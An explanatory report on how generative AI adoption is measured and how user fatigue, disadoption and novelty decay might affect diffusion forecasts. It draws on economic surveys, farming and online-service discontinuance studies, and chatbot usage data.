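# User fatigue, abandonment and the spread of AI

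## What adoption figures and diffusion forecasts measure

Some people and firms that take up a new technology later stop using it, use it less once the novelty has passed, or go back to doing the work another way. Generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio or video in response to prompts, has spread quickly since 2022, and many forecasts assume it will keep spreading. How far to lower those forecasts to account for tired or disappointed users depends first on what the published figures count. When someone stops using AI tools, the number of people who used one this week falls, but the number who have ever tried one stays the same.

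### The S-shaped curve

Diffusion is the spread of a technology through a population. Comin and Mestieri (2013) explain in *Technology Diffusion* that economists have traditionally measured it by dividing the number of producers who have adopted a technology by the number who could. That share usually follows an S-shaped curve over time, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then levelling off as few non-adopters remain. The economist Zvi Griliches fitted such a curve to the spread of hybrid corn across American states in 1957, and later researchers did the same for heart drugs, for an antibiotic among doctors in four cities, and for 22 manufacturing processes and machines in Britain. Three quantities define the curve: its final level, its speed, and its position in time.

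Several kinds of model explain the slow start. In epidemic models, people learn about a technology only from those who already have it, so news spreads slowly while there are few users. In other models, firms differ in what a technology would cost or earn them, and those with the most to gain adopt first. In a third group, early adopters experiment with rival options until one attracts many imitators. These models explain why people start when they do, without depending on anyone stopping. The traditional measure of adoption also leaves out stopping, because it assumes that an adopter pays once and can then use the technology indefinitely at no extra cost. That assumption fits a machine bought outright better than a monthly subscription.

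Adoption in this sense, the first use or purchase, happens only once, and anyone who has adopted remains an ever-user. The share of ever-users in a fixed group of people therefore cannot fall, though a national share can slip a little because people die, move or misremember. *New CCIA Study Finds Three in Four Americans Have Used Generative AI* (Wham, 2026) reports the results of a study that the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade body, announced in November 2026. It found that 75% of American adults have used generative AI, up from 45% two years earlier, and that 30% use it every day. The remaining 45% of adults, who have used it but don't use it daily, include weekly and occasional users as well as anyone who has quit.

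Current users are people who used the technology within some recent period, and their share can fall. In August 2026, 40.5% of employed respondents used generative AI for work, according to Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which reports a national survey of Americans aged 18 to 64. Three months earlier, the figure was 45.2% (Nordqvist, 2026, *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*). The share of all work hours spent using it also fell, from 6.3% to 5.3%. Despite its title, the tracker measures current use, as do most of the "adoption rates" in the news.

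A third quantity is intensity of use, meaning how often a current user uses the technology, for how many tasks, or how much they spend on it. Comin and Mestieri illustrate it with payment cards. The number of card transactions per head is the share of people who have a card multiplied by the average number of transactions per cardholder, and the traditional measure captures only the share who have a card. When intensity is included, an S-curve often fits poorly. In work that Comin and Mestieri review, researchers found a poor fit in 53% of 3,921 technology-country pairs. The most common reason was a ceiling that kept rising, as with cars, personal computers and card terminals, where use per head kept growing past the point at which an S-curve should flatten. The researchers had already excluded hundreds of cases in which use was shrinking because something better had come along, as with sailing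 ships and Bessemer steel, so accounting for intensity can either raise or lower a forecast.

### One firm over one year

A hypothetical firm with the same 100 employees all year shows how much these measures can differ. In January it gives everyone access to an AI writing assistant, and 40 people start using it. By December, 16 of those 40 have stopped. Another 20 people first try the assistant between January and December, and 16 of them are still using it in December.

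| | January | December |
|---|---|---|
| Ever-users | 40 | 60 |
| Current users | 40 | 40 |
| Hours a week per current user | 2 | 3 |
| Total hours a week | 80 | 120 |

Retention is the share of a group of adopters who still use the technology after a stated time. Of the 40 people who started together in the January cohort, 24 still used the tool after eleven months, so retention was 60%. Across the whole firm, 20 people have disadopted the tool, meaning they started using it and later stopped.

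Depending on the measure, a manager could report 50% growth in adoption, no growth in current use, or the loss of two in every five people who started in January. Yet the firm's total hours of use are 50% higher than at the start. Departures alone can raise the average hours per user. If the 16 people who left the January cohort had each used the assistant for one hour a week, the 24 who stayed were already averaging about 2.7 hours before the others left. How much a departure matters depends on how much the person was using the tool, which a headcount does not record.

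### New respondents or the same ones

Researchers can track current use by surveying new respondents each time (a repeated cross-section) or by returning to the same people (a panel).

At the invented firm, a repeated cross-section would find 40% using the assistant in January and 40% in December, give or take sampling error. That result is consistent with nobody stopping during the year, but also with all 40 users stopping and 40 colleagues taking their place. A panel would show that 24 people used the assistant both times, 16 left, 16 joined, and 44 used it neither time. Two interviews would still miss the 4 people who started and stopped in between, unless the interviewer also asked about past use. Some panel respondents also drop out, and if people who have given up on AI are more likely to skip a questionnaire about it, the panel will overstate retention.

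The tracker publishes one national share for each round of the Real-Time Population Survey, which *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) describes as a repeated national survey. The drop from 45.2% to 40.5% is therefore a net change. It could mean that 5 workers in 100 stopped using AI and none started, or that 12 stopped and 7 started. A round typically brings in 5,000 to 6,000 responses, and chance alone would not usually move the figure by nearly five points in samples of that size. The time of year is not an obvious explanation either, since the share rose between the same two rounds in 2025. But the drop is a single reading. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, a quarterly series by Bick, Blandin and Deming, shows an earlier drop from 33.3% to 31.0% in late 2024, and two quarters later the share was above 33.3%.

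The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, the main official survey of American firms, lies between the two designs. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) describes a sample of about 1.2 million businesses, divided into six groups. The Bureau questions each group once every 12 weeks for a year. About 10% of businesses responded in the months around the end of 2025. The Bureau therefore has several answers from some firms, enough to identify one that stopped using AI within the year, but its regular releases give totals.

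### Why 18%, 41% and 78% can describe the same economy

Measures of AI adoption taken at almost the same date can differ by a factor of four. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve Board note published in April, compares three surveys from November and December 2025.

| Survey | Who answers | What counts as use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey (Census Bureau) | Businesses | AI in any business function in the last two weeks | 18% of firms |
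| Real-Time Population Survey | Individuals | Generative AI for one's job | 41% of workers |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty (Atlanta Fed) | Senior executives | Any of seven kinds of AI technology at the firm | 78% of the labour force works at such firms |

The invented firm would count differently in each of the three figures. The Census Bureau would count it as one firm that uses AI. In a survey of individuals, its employees would count as 40 users and 60 non-users. In the Atlanta Fed's estimate, all 100 would count as working at a firm that has adopted AI, including the 40 who have never opened the assistant and the 20 who have stopped using it.

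Firm size explains part of the difference. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of American firms and hold about 27% of the jobs, while those with 250 or more make up 0.9% of firms and hold 56% of the jobs. Large firms use AI more, so an estimate that weights each firm by its number of employees comes out higher than one that counts every firm once. Allen thinks the difference in weighting, together with the larger firms in the Atlanta Fed's sample, probably explains a considerable share of the gap between 18% and 78%.

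The Census data suggest that weighting alone explains only part of the 60-point gap. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that weighting the Bureau's results by employment raised the share from 18% to 32%, a difference of 14 points. The Atlanta Fed's figure was already 69% before weighting.

Much of the rest probably comes from differences in the questions and in who answers them. The Atlanta Fed's seven categories of AI include robotics and autonomous vehicles, and its figure drops from 78% to 54% when only large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, are counted. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked about AI "in producing goods or services". When it changed the question to cover any business function, the share of firms jumped from 10% to 17% without any firm having to change what it did, as Goldschlag recounts in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*. Under the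 new wording, the figure stayed between 17% and 20% up to May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Executives may also know more about their firms than whoever fills in the Census form, since 10% to 11% of Census respondents answer that they do not know, and executives may feel some pressure to report that they are using AI.

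Bonney and colleagues found that firms whose workers use AI for their tasks account for 41% of employment. In the Real-Time Population Survey, 41% of workers reported using generative AI. The first figure should be well above the second, because it counts everyone at those firms, including people who do not use AI. The two surveys cover somewhat different populations, but the more likely explanations are that some firms do not know their staff use AI or that some workers overstate their use.

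The three headline figures give little information about how intensively people use AI. In the November 2025 round of the Real-Time Population Survey, 41% of workers used generative AI at all, 35% had used it in the previous week and 12% had used it daily. Bick and colleagues call current use "widespread but shallow" because people use AI in many occupations and tasks, but in most of them fewer than half of the workers do.

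Allen considers the Census survey the best source for the share of businesses using AI, and the Real-Time Population Survey the best source for the share of workers using it. He treats the 78% as an upper bound on how many people have access to AI at work. The 78% is the least useful of the three figures for studying abandonment, because an employer still counts as an adopter even if an employee ignores the tool for years.

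### Two kinds of forecast

Forecasts of deployment speed predict who will use AI and by when. People often confuse them with forecasts of economic impact, which predict what that use will add to output or productivity.

Deployment forecasts are fairly easy to check. TechInformed reported on a working paper from the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis that compared the AI use firms told the Census Bureau they expected with the use they reported six months later. In the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25%, but it grew by 14%. Their forecasts were closer by the fourth quarter of 2025, when just over 20% expected to use AI within six months and just over 21% did.

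AI's impact is harder to forecast than its deployment. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) asked nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia to forecast both. Of the firms, 69% already used AI and 75% expected to within three years. The executives estimated that AI had raised productivity by about 0.3% over the previous three years, with nine in ten seeing no effect, and would raise it by 1.4% over the next three. The share of firms using AI grows by less than a tenth, while the productivity gain grows almost fivefold. Nearly all of the expected gain must come from firms that already have AI and will use it more or get more out of it. The executives' impact forecast is therefore far more vulnerable to fading enthusiasm than their deployment forecast.

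Economists disagree about AI's effect on productivity by much more than executives do. Yotzov and colleagues cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise American total factor productivity, the output obtained from a given amount of labour and capital, by at most 0.66% over ten years. They compare it with a forecast by Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of Goldman Sachs that generative AI could add 1.5 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth for a decade, which compounds to about 16%. The two forecasts use different measures of productivity, but that explains only part of the gap. If the Goldman Sachs forecast assumed half as many users and nothing else changed, it would still be more than ten times as high as Acemoglu's.

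Quitting doesn't change a forecast of how many people will ever have used AI. It lowers a forecast of current users, unless the forecaster extrapolated from data on current use, which already reflect past quitting. Its effect on economic impact depends on who quits and how much their use was worth. Fatigue and abandonment may therefore lower forecasts of how fast AI is deployed by a different amount than forecasts of what it adds to the economy.

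## Disadoption and its causes

Disadoption requires both earlier adoption and a complete stop in use. Someone who hears about an AI tool but never tries it has not disadopted it, nor has someone who uses it half as often as last year.

Older diffusion studies call disadoption "discontinuance". The sociologist Everett Rogers, whose book *Diffusion of Innovations* supplied much of the field's vocabulary, defined it as "the decision to reject an innovation after having previously adopted it". Vrain, Wilson and Andrews (2022) use that definition in *The discontinuance of low carbon digital products and services*. Rogers put discontinuance at the end of a sequence in which a person learns of an innovation, forms an opinion of it, decides to adopt it, uses it, and then looks for confirmation that adopting it was right. Some people don't find that confirmation and reverse their decision.

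### Leaving for something better, or leaving disappointed

Rogers distinguished replacement, in which people drop a technology for a better one, from disenchantment, in which they drop it because it disappoints them. A woman who sells her CD player because she now streams music has replaced it. If she sells it because the discs kept skipping, and goes back to the radio, she is disenchanted. The maker of the CD player loses a customer either way, but the recorded music business loses a listener only in the second case.

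Neither label fits someone who stops because the job is finished. Kielmeyer (2003), in *Discontinuance of Innovations*, surveyed 299 users of an educational product for home-schooling families and treated "completion" as a separate outcome. The number of primary-school-age children in a family was one of six predictors of whether it stayed or left. A family whose children have outgrown the product can leave without being dissatisfied with it.

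*Understanding Post-Adoption Behavior in the Context of Online Services* (Parthasarathy and Bhattacherjee, 1998) applied Rogers's distinction to subscribers. It tested 11 hypotheses from diffusion theory in a field survey of online-service users. The survey compared people who had left with people who had stayed, then compared the leavers by their reason for leaving. Leavers and stayers already differed when they signed up. They had heard about the service from different sources, used it to different degrees, and differed in whether they used complementary products. Leavers also found the service less useful and less compatible with their needs.

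Among people who left the service, later adopters were more likely to leave through disenchantment than through replacement. Disenchanted leavers had relied more on what others told them, and had used the service less from the start, than people who left for something better. If AI follows the same pattern, the last people to adopt it will be the most likely to give up on it altogether, and a forecast that applies the first wave's leaving rate to everyone will be too optimistic.

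Early adopters leave too. In *How do adopters transition between new and incumbent channels* (2019), Overby and Ransbotham analysed more than 50 million purchases by used-car dealers over about six years, when an electronic channel competed with physical buying. Some of the earliest dealers to buy electronically used both channels, some abruptly stopped buying physically, and some went back to physical buying. The leavers in the British study by Vrain and colleagues also looked more like early adopters than late ones, as they were relatively young and open to change. The researchers had expected a lack of competence to explain why people left, but the leavers scored higher on digital skills than the people who stayed.

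### Five forms of stopping

In *Toward a refined conceptualization of IS discontinuance*, Soliman and Rinta-Kahila (2020) reviewed 55 studies, published between 1991 and 2017, of people and organisations that stopped using information systems. The studies used "discontinuance" for quite different kinds of behaviour, which the reviewers sorted into five forms.

| Form | When it happens | Typical reason |
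|---|---|---|
| Rejection | After hearing of the system, before using it | Expected drawbacks outweigh expected benefits |
| Regressive discontinuance | Soon after first use, before a routine forms | The experience falls short of expectations |
| Quitting | After a period of continued use, with no plan to return | The user's needs or circumstances change |
| Temporary discontinuance | Between periods of use | Poor support, a bad fit with the task, or a wish for a break |
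| Replacement | After a period of continued use | Another system looks better |

Soliman and Rinta-Kahila include rejection for completeness, though it falls outside the definition of disadoption and they concede that some readers would leave it out. When people talk of a tool that someone "tried once", they usually mean regressive discontinuance. The standard explanation is that users form expectations before they start and leave when the experience falls short, so advertising can cause them to leave as easily as a bad product can. Users' views of themselves also matter. In one reviewed study, medical sales representatives who overrated their computer skills took up new technology quickly and dropped it just as quickly. Only three of the 55 studies covered such early exits, while more than half dealt with quitting.

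Whether someone has quit or is taking a break depends on what they intend, so nobody can tell from a usage log on the day they stop. One study in the review followed up students who appeared to have abandoned an online system for submitting assignments, and most of them expected to use it again. People who had stopped using a system at work or in their studies tended to be willing to return once someone fixed the problem that had driven them away. Some of that willingness may be resignation, since employees know that their employer will decide whether the system stays.

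Soliman and Rinta-Kahila also object to studies that combine different things in a single measure. One survey of Facebook users built a single score from three statements: that the respondent would close the account, would use another social network, and would use Facebook far less. A person who agrees only with the third is still a user. Surveys of the intention to quit AI may have the same problem.

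*Reasoning about Discontinuance of Information System Use* (Recker, 2016) counts someone as having discontinued a system only if they continue the same task without it. Doing the task with a different system is replacement, and inventing a new routine to avoid the official system is a workaround. Recker's definition is narrower than Rogers's, but it picks out the case that should worry an AI forecaster most, in which the work still needs doing and the worker prefers to do it without AI.

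### Rice and maize

Farming supplies some of the best evidence on disadoption, because researchers can compare what farmers gave up with what they went back to.

The System of Rice Intensification is a set of farming practices devised in Madagascar in the 1980s. Farmers transplant seedlings early, space them widely, weed often and let the fields dry out occasionally. The method needs no new seed and no chemicals. Three studies in Madagascar found that it yielded an average of 6.2 to 6.8 tonnes a hectare, compared with 2.0 to 3.4 tonnes for traditional methods. In *The Complex Dynamics of Smallholder Technology Adoption*, Moser and Barrett (2003) investigated why so few farmers used it. They took a census of households in five villages in 2000, then surveyed 317 households and asked farmers to recall how much land they had farmed with the method each year since 1993.

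A quarter of the farmers had tried it and 15% were still using it, so 40% of those who tried it had stopped. The share who stopped ranged from 19% in one village to 100% in another. Nobody in the sample who stopped went back to it.

The method's weak point was that it took 19% to 54% more labour than traditional rice growing, and farmers had to check the water in their fields every day. The extra work also fell in the months when poor families had run out of rice and needed to earn wages on other people's land. Off-season crops, another innovation in the same area, show how much timing mattered. Farmers had to buy seed and fertiliser for these crops, but they planted them just after the rice harvest, when they had money and time. In one of the five villages, 80% of households grew them, and none had given them up.

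Probably only some of the rice farmers were wrong to drop the method. Households with a salaried job were more likely both to try it and to drop it. They could afford the experiment, but Moser and Barrett think their time was worth more elsewhere, which would make dropping it a sound decision. Farmers who started on a small plot were also more likely to drop the method, and they may have judged it on too poor a trial. Farmers were more likely to continue if more of their neighbours had used the method the year before. They could have been learning from each other, or they could have disliked standing out, in which case some gave up a profitable method.

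The large average gains don't prove that farmers were wrong to abandon the method, either. Moser and Barrett cite a 52% rise in output per unit of labour for the median farmer, but that figure comes from farmers who were using the method, and those who left may have been the ones it suited least. When Moser and Barrett controlled for fixed differences between farmers, the apparent benefit of experience disappeared, which suggests that much of the success came from the skill and motivation of particular farmers.

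Hybrid maize in Kenya is more direct evidence that leaving a technology can be rational. Griliches based his S-shaped curve on the spread of this kind of seed across the American states, where farmers now plant almost nothing else. Kenyan trials showed gains of 40% to 100%, yet the share of farmers planting it stopped rising. Suri (2009), in *Selection and Comparative Advantage in Technology Adoption*, used a panel of just over 1,200 households to find out why. About 90% of them had planted hybrid seed at some point. The overall share using it hardly changed between 1997 and 2004, but 30% of households switched into or out of it across three survey rounds, and 39% did so across four.

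Kenyan farmers have to buy hybrid seed again every season, because replanted seed loses most of its advantage. Each season is therefore a new decision, much like renewing a subscription. In Suri's model a farmer plants hybrid when the extra yield is worth more than the extra cost of seed and fertiliser plus the cost of getting hold of them. Suri let both sides of that comparison vary from farm to farm and found three groups:

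- A small group would have gained the most, about 150% in yield, but lived far from any seller and did not plant hybrid.
- A larger group had lower but still high returns and planted it every season.
- The households that switched in and out had net returns of about zero.

The switchers were not mistaken to leave. They lost little by it, and their leaving reduced the country's maize output very little. Multiplying the number of leavers by the average return, which Suri put at 60%, would badly overstate the loss.

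Suri's conclusion depends on farmers knowing their own returns. That is a fair assumption for seed that the average household had first planted 19 years earlier, but a much weaker one for an AI tool that people have had for three years and that has changed several times since they first tried it.

### Services are easier to drop than machines

Vrain and colleagues studied products closer to software. They surveyed 995 people in Britain in summer 2019 and again at the end of 2020 about 16 digital innovations that could cut carbon emissions, including car clubs, meal kits, e-bikes and smart heating. Each person answered detailed questions about one innovation. Of the 350 people who were using their assigned innovation in 2019, 168 (48%) had stopped by the second survey.

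Services were 2.24 times as likely to lose a user as physical products, probably because people have already spent money on the products. The owner of an e-bike wants to get some use out of it, whereas someone who stops opening a ride-sharing app has no unused purchase at home to feel bad about. Most AI tools are more like the app in this respect.

Surveying the same people twice avoids relying on leavers' memories, since they may remember a service as worse than it seemed at the time. On a five-point scale, leavers' ratings of convenience fell by 0.44 points between the two surveys, while stayers' ratings barely changed. Leavers also reported hearing fewer good things about the innovation from other people. But the surveys don't show which change came first. People may have stopped because they came to like the service less, or talked about it less because they had stopped. Money also played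 a part, with 35% of leavers saying their finances had worsened, compared with 24% of stayers.

Vrain and colleagues found that Covid-19 affected leavers and stayers about equally and concluded that it did not drive the leaving. That conclusion goes too far, because a shock that affects everyone equally can still raise the number who leave, even if it cannot explain why one person left and another stayed. A commuter who gave up sharing lifts in 2020, for example, may have stopped travelling to work. The researchers acknowledge that with only two surveys they could not separate pauses from permanent exits, so the 48% is best read as an upper limit on lasting disenchantment in this group.

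A wave of abandonment can also be temporary. ClickZ's *3 Million Users Take Their Banking Offline* reported survey figures showing that the number of Americans banking online rose from 6.2 million in 1998 to 6.3 million in 1999. If the 3 million in the headline all left within that year, about as many must have joined. Online share trading grew by 53% over the same period, and only 3% of traders gave it up, so general weariness with the internet cannot have been why people left online banking. Dataquest, a market research firm, predicted at the time that the number of households banking by computer would more than triple within five years. Online banking did become ordinary, though a sceptic in 1999 could have taken the flat total as a sign that it had reached its limit.

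Continued use doesn't prove satisfaction either. Furneaux and Wade (2017), in *Impediments to Information Systems Replacement*, surveyed 112 senior managers responsible for information systems and found that they were less inclined to replace an obsolete system when replacing it looked risky. Heavy past investment and complexity made replacement look riskier. A firm could therefore keep an AI tool that is built into its accounts after the tool stops being useful, while a somewhat useful chatbot subscription is cancelled in a slow month.

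### Three hard cases

A translator who used AI for a year and now translates without it is a clear case of disadoption. Because the translator still does the work, this departure counts fully against diffusion. How other cases should be counted depends on what the person has stopped using and for how long.

When a worker moves from one chatbot to another, the first supplier records vendor churn. Soliman and Rinta-Kahila discuss the same situation with web browsers, where a person who swaps one for another has replaced a product but is still using the technology. They leave open how different the replacement must be to count as a new technology, and mention the move from a basic mobile phone to a smartphone as a doubtful case. In this report, the worker counts as having left if the forecast concerns the first supplier's revenue, but not if it concerns the use of generative AI.

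An accountant stops opening a chatbot because the same model is now built into her spreadsheet. If she uses it there, her use still counts towards diffusion. But she may answer no if asked in a survey whether she has used generative AI in the past week, because she thinks of the feature as part of the spreadsheet. The survey would then show a decline that never happened. If she instead ignores the feature and does the sums herself, she has disadopted AI, even though her employer is still paying for it.

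A teacher who uses AI only at exam time has not disadopted it, but a survey may count him as a non-user. Suppose he uses it most days for six weeks a year to write and mark papers. A survey of AI use in the last two weeks would count him only if it reached him during those six weeks or the two weeks after, which is 8 weeks out of 52. Out of 100 such teachers, a survey spread evenly over the year would count about 15 as current users, and one held in the autumn might count none. These teachers limit the spread of AI only in that they use it for few hours a year, and a forecaster who applied the exam-season figure to the whole year would overestimate use.

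The teacher's case also shows why a definition of disadoption needs to state a period of non-use, which should be longer than the usual gap between uses. Three months without AI is little evidence that he has stopped using it, but if he sets the next exam season's papers by hand, he has. Three months would be enough evidence for someone who used to open a chatbot every morning.

### A product that changes every few months

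The rice method and the maize seed changed little while researchers studied farmers abandoning them. An early Kenyan hybrid yielded 40% more than the variety before it. The next two releases added 16% and 12%, and a later one added 1%. In Suri's data, about 70% of plots were planted with a variety from 1986, so a farmer who gave up hybrid seed in 1997 would have found nearly the same product on sale in 2004.

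Someone who gave up on a chatbot in 2023 because it invented references would find a very different one today. So the fact that no rice farmer in Moser and Barrett's sample came back is weak evidence that people who leave AI won't. A modest improvement could also turn switchers with returns near zero into steady users. If a better product brings someone back, what had counted as quitting becomes a temporary break in the five-form classification.

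Better AI tools won't automatically win back people who have stopped using them. Those people have to notice the improvement, and Vrain and colleagues found that leavers were hearing less praise from others. Expectations can rise with quality, so a better tool may disappoint as many people as the old one did. The improvement also has to address the reason people left. Forty percent of adopters gave up the rice method even though it roughly doubled yields, largely, it seems, because it demanded so much time and supervision. If people stop using AI because checking its output takes too long, a model that needs less checking might win them back, but one that only writes better may not.

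The older cases are much more useful for predicting who will stop using AI than how many people will. People with little to gain and those whose time is valuable leave first, and they leave more readily when they lose nothing by doing so. The cases also make it likely that many people will be leaving AI at any given time, even while the total number of users holds steady or grows. Leaving rates for one rice-growing method, promoted by one organisation, differed fivefold among five villages, so there is little reason to apply figures such as 40% or 48% to AI. None of these studies followed people who had left to see how many came back after a large improvement in the product.

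## Novelty decay

Novelty decay is a fall in a tool's use or benefit caused by its newness wearing off, while the tool and the task stay the same. It can end in disadoption, but many people who tire of a tool keep the app and open it less often. Their use can then stay at a lower level for years.

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot 30 questions a week in her first month and 12 a week in her fourth. She may have spent the first month asking for comic poems about her colleagues and then got bored. She may have learned to ask better, so that she gets a usable recipe in one attempt instead of three, and the 12 questions may be worth as much to her as the 30 were. Or she may have been planning a wedding that has now taken place. Her question count is the same in all three cases, but only the first is novelty decay.

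Average use can also fall without anyone changing their habits, because the group of users changes from month to month. If 100 people each ask a chatbot 20 questions a week and 300 newcomers join who each ask 4, the average drops from 20 to 8, even though the original 100 ask as many as before.

Total use can mislead in the other direction. In this invented example, each cohort's questions fall to 80% of their starting level in the second month, 70% in the third and 65% in the fourth.

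| Questions asked by people who started in | January | February | March | April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 1,000 | 800 | 700 | 650 |
| February | – | 1,500 | 1,200 | 1,050 |
| March | – | – | 2,000 | 1,600 |
| Total | 1,000 | 2,300 | 3,900 | 3,300 |

Total use almost quadruples by March, even though the users in every cohort ask less each month after their first. In April nobody new signs up, and total use falls by 15%. A forecaster who had only the totals up to March would have had no warning of the fall.

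### Isolating the effect of newness

To measure novelty decay, a researcher should follow a cohort and count people who stop using the tool as zeros in the average. The study must also run well past the first few weeks, because a one-month trial covers only the period when the tool is new. Measuring benefit also requires a comparison group without the tool, so that the researcher can compare the early advantage with the later one.

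A researcher who follows a single cohort cannot separate the effect of experience from the effect of events such as a new model or the summer holidays, because everyone in the cohort started at the same time and gains experience as the calendar advances. Comparing people on the same day who started at different times avoids this problem, but early starters may differ from later ones in ways other than experience.

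Assigning start dates by lottery would solve both problems. If half an office gets a tool in January and the other half gets it in July, both halves have the same version in the same season by August. They differ only in experience, since the first half has had the tool for seven months and the second for one. The comparison would still mix the effects of lost novelty and learning, so the researcher would need to measure the work people get done as well as the questions they ask.

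### Classrooms, fitness trackers and robots

In *Reconsidering Research on Learning from Media* (1983), the education researcher Richard Clark argued that a medium affects learning no more than a delivery lorry affects the nutrition of the people who eat the groceries. When pupils taught by computer did better, he credited better teaching methods or the extra effort pupils make with something new. Part of his evidence was a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of many studies, by Kulik, Bangert and Williams (1983), *Effects of Computer-Based Teaching on Secondary School Students*. Computer teaching raised test scores by 0.56 standard deviations in studies of up to four weeks, 0.30 in studies of five to eight weeks, and 0.20 in longer ones. These gains would move an average pupil up to about the 71st percentile in the shortest studies and the 58th in the longest.

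If novelty explains the whole difference, about two-thirds of the early benefit was temporary. But the meta-analysis compared different studies rather than following the same pupils over time, and short studies may differ in other ways, for example by testing a narrow topic straight after teaching it. Clark also acknowledged that a review of college courses had found no such pattern.

In *Gamification suffers from the novelty effect but benefits from the familiarization effect* (2022), Rodrigues and colleagues followed 756 students on introductory programming courses in Brazil for 14 weeks. Some used course software with game elements and others used a version without them. The effect of the game elements began to shrink after four weeks and kept shrinking for two to six weeks, then partly recovered. A study that stopped at week eight could have recorded the decline and missed the recovery.

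A short study of fitness trackers can be misleading about long-term use. *Determinants for Sustained Use of an Activity Tracker* (Hermsen et al., 2017) followed 711 people who were given trackers. After 100 days 74% were still using them, but after 320 days only 16% were. Flat batteries and broken or lost trackers were among the main reasons people gave for stopping, so not all of the decline was due to boredom.

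*Why Do They Refuse to Use My Robot?* (De Graaf, Ben Allouch and van Dijk, 2017) describes a study that placed 70 small robots in people's homes for six months. It concluded that a robot must be enjoyable and easy to use to attract people at first, and useful to keep them. By that standard, chatbots seem fairly likely to keep their users. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 61% of American chatbot users thought chatbots helped their productivity, while only 36% enjoyed using them a fair amount or a great deal. People who use a tool without enjoying it much have less to lose when its novelty fades. However, the survey answers come only from current users, so they leave out anyone who had already lost interest and stopped.

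### What happens to people who stay with a chatbot

The published consumer figures closest to cohort curves are in OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, a summary of a 2025 study of 1.5 million conversations. It reports that cohorts of users became more active over time as models improved and people found new uses. TechSpot's coverage of the study, however, reported that long-term users' daily messages often stayed flat for long periods and rose only after a new feature or upgrade. According to a summary of the study on Slashdot, long-term users' activity had been flat since June 2025, and new users provided almost all the recent growth.

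These accounts are compatible. A cohort whose use holds steady for months and then rises with each release is more active at the end than at the start. If the rises are novelty effects, such as people trying out an image generator for a fortnight, use should drop back afterwards. TechSpot describes long flat stretches, which are evidence against strong novelty decay among the people who stayed. The plateau reported by Slashdot had lasted three months at most when the study came out.

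OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (June 2026) reports that users sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start, and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The sample was 0.1% of the accounts created between mid-October 2025 and the start of May 2026, with activity recorded to the end of May. Only people who joined by the end of November could have reached six months, so the six-month comparison depends on about six weeks of sign-ups.

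The doubling in the number of kinds of task is weak evidence against novelty decay, because OpenAI counted every kind a person had ever tried, and that number cannot fall, just as a count of everyone who has ever used AI cannot.

The 50% rise is more informative, but its meaning depends on whether the average counts people who left. OpenAI excluded accounts that sent nothing in their first 28 days, but does not say whether someone who stopped in the third month stayed in the average as a zero. Suppose 100 people join and 60 of them have stopped after six months. If the average includes all 100, the group sends 50% more messages than at the start, which would be strong evidence against novelty decay. If it includes only the 40 who remain, the group sends 40% fewer, which would be compatible with a lot of novelty decay.

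A retention curve would settle whether people use ChatGPT less as the novelty wears off. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), last updated in October, charts what people use ChatGPT for, where they live and how old they are, but not how many users from each sign-up cohort are still active.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, acknowledges the same gap. Its March 2026 study of a million conversations found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely than newer users to have a successful conversation (Anthropic, 2026). The advantage was about 3 points when both groups were doing the same narrow task, and 4 points after further controls such as country and choice of model. Claude itself judged whether a conversation succeeded.

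The result could arise because users learn with experience, because disappointed users leave, or both. Anthropic notes that it does not observe people who signed up a year ago and no longer use Claude. Experienced users were also more likely to go back and forth with Claude on a piece of work, so there is little sign that experience leads people to ask less.

Anthropic's data also show a changing user base. Sign-ups rose from about February 2026 and brought in more casual users. Between November and February, personal conversations grew from 35% to 42% of the total on Claude's consumer site, and the average wage attached to the tasks people brought fell from $49.30 to $47.90 an hour. Anthropic attributes this mainly to more simple factual questions, such as sports results, and to programmers moving their work to a different Anthropic product, so it need not mean that serious users drifted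 into trivia. Coursework fell from 19% to 12%, partly because students in some countries were on holiday. ChatGPT's users are changing too. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that the share of messages from people aged 35 or over rose by more than 10 percentage points in a year in France and Czechia.

Time spent in the apps provides a rough check that doesn't rely on the companies' own reports. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* reports that ChatGPT users spent an average of 17 minutes a day in the app in November 2025, about 6% more than in March. Users of Google's Gemini averaged 11 minutes, up about 120%. ChatGPT's weekly users roughly tripled over about a year. If the new users spent less time in the app, existing users must have maintained or increased their use for the average to rise. But new users could equally have kept the average up through heavy use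 in their first enthusiastic weeks.

### Leaving a model without leaving AI

Some of the steepest published declines are in the use of a single version of one model. OpenRouter gives its customers, many of them software developers, access to hundreds of AI models through one account. *State of AI* (2026), a study of its records, plots the share of each model's new users who were still using it in later months. The best cohorts were people who started with Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025 or Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, and about 40% of them were still active in the fifth month. In most other cohorts, the share was much lower.

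Tunguz (2026), an investor, compares these figures with retention over a similar period of roughly 90% for business software, 80% for Facebook and Instagram, and a few percent for a typical mobile game. The AI figures are for single versions of a model, while the others are for whole products, so the comparison doesn't show that AI is a passing fad. Tunguz also estimates that the leading model holds its position for an average of 41 days. At that rate, the lead would change three or four times in five months, so 40% retention is perhaps surprisingly high.

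Using OpenRouter records from January 2024 to April 2026, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) report in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* that the average account used more than five models and 70% used at least two providers. When customers like these drop a model, they usually replace it with another.

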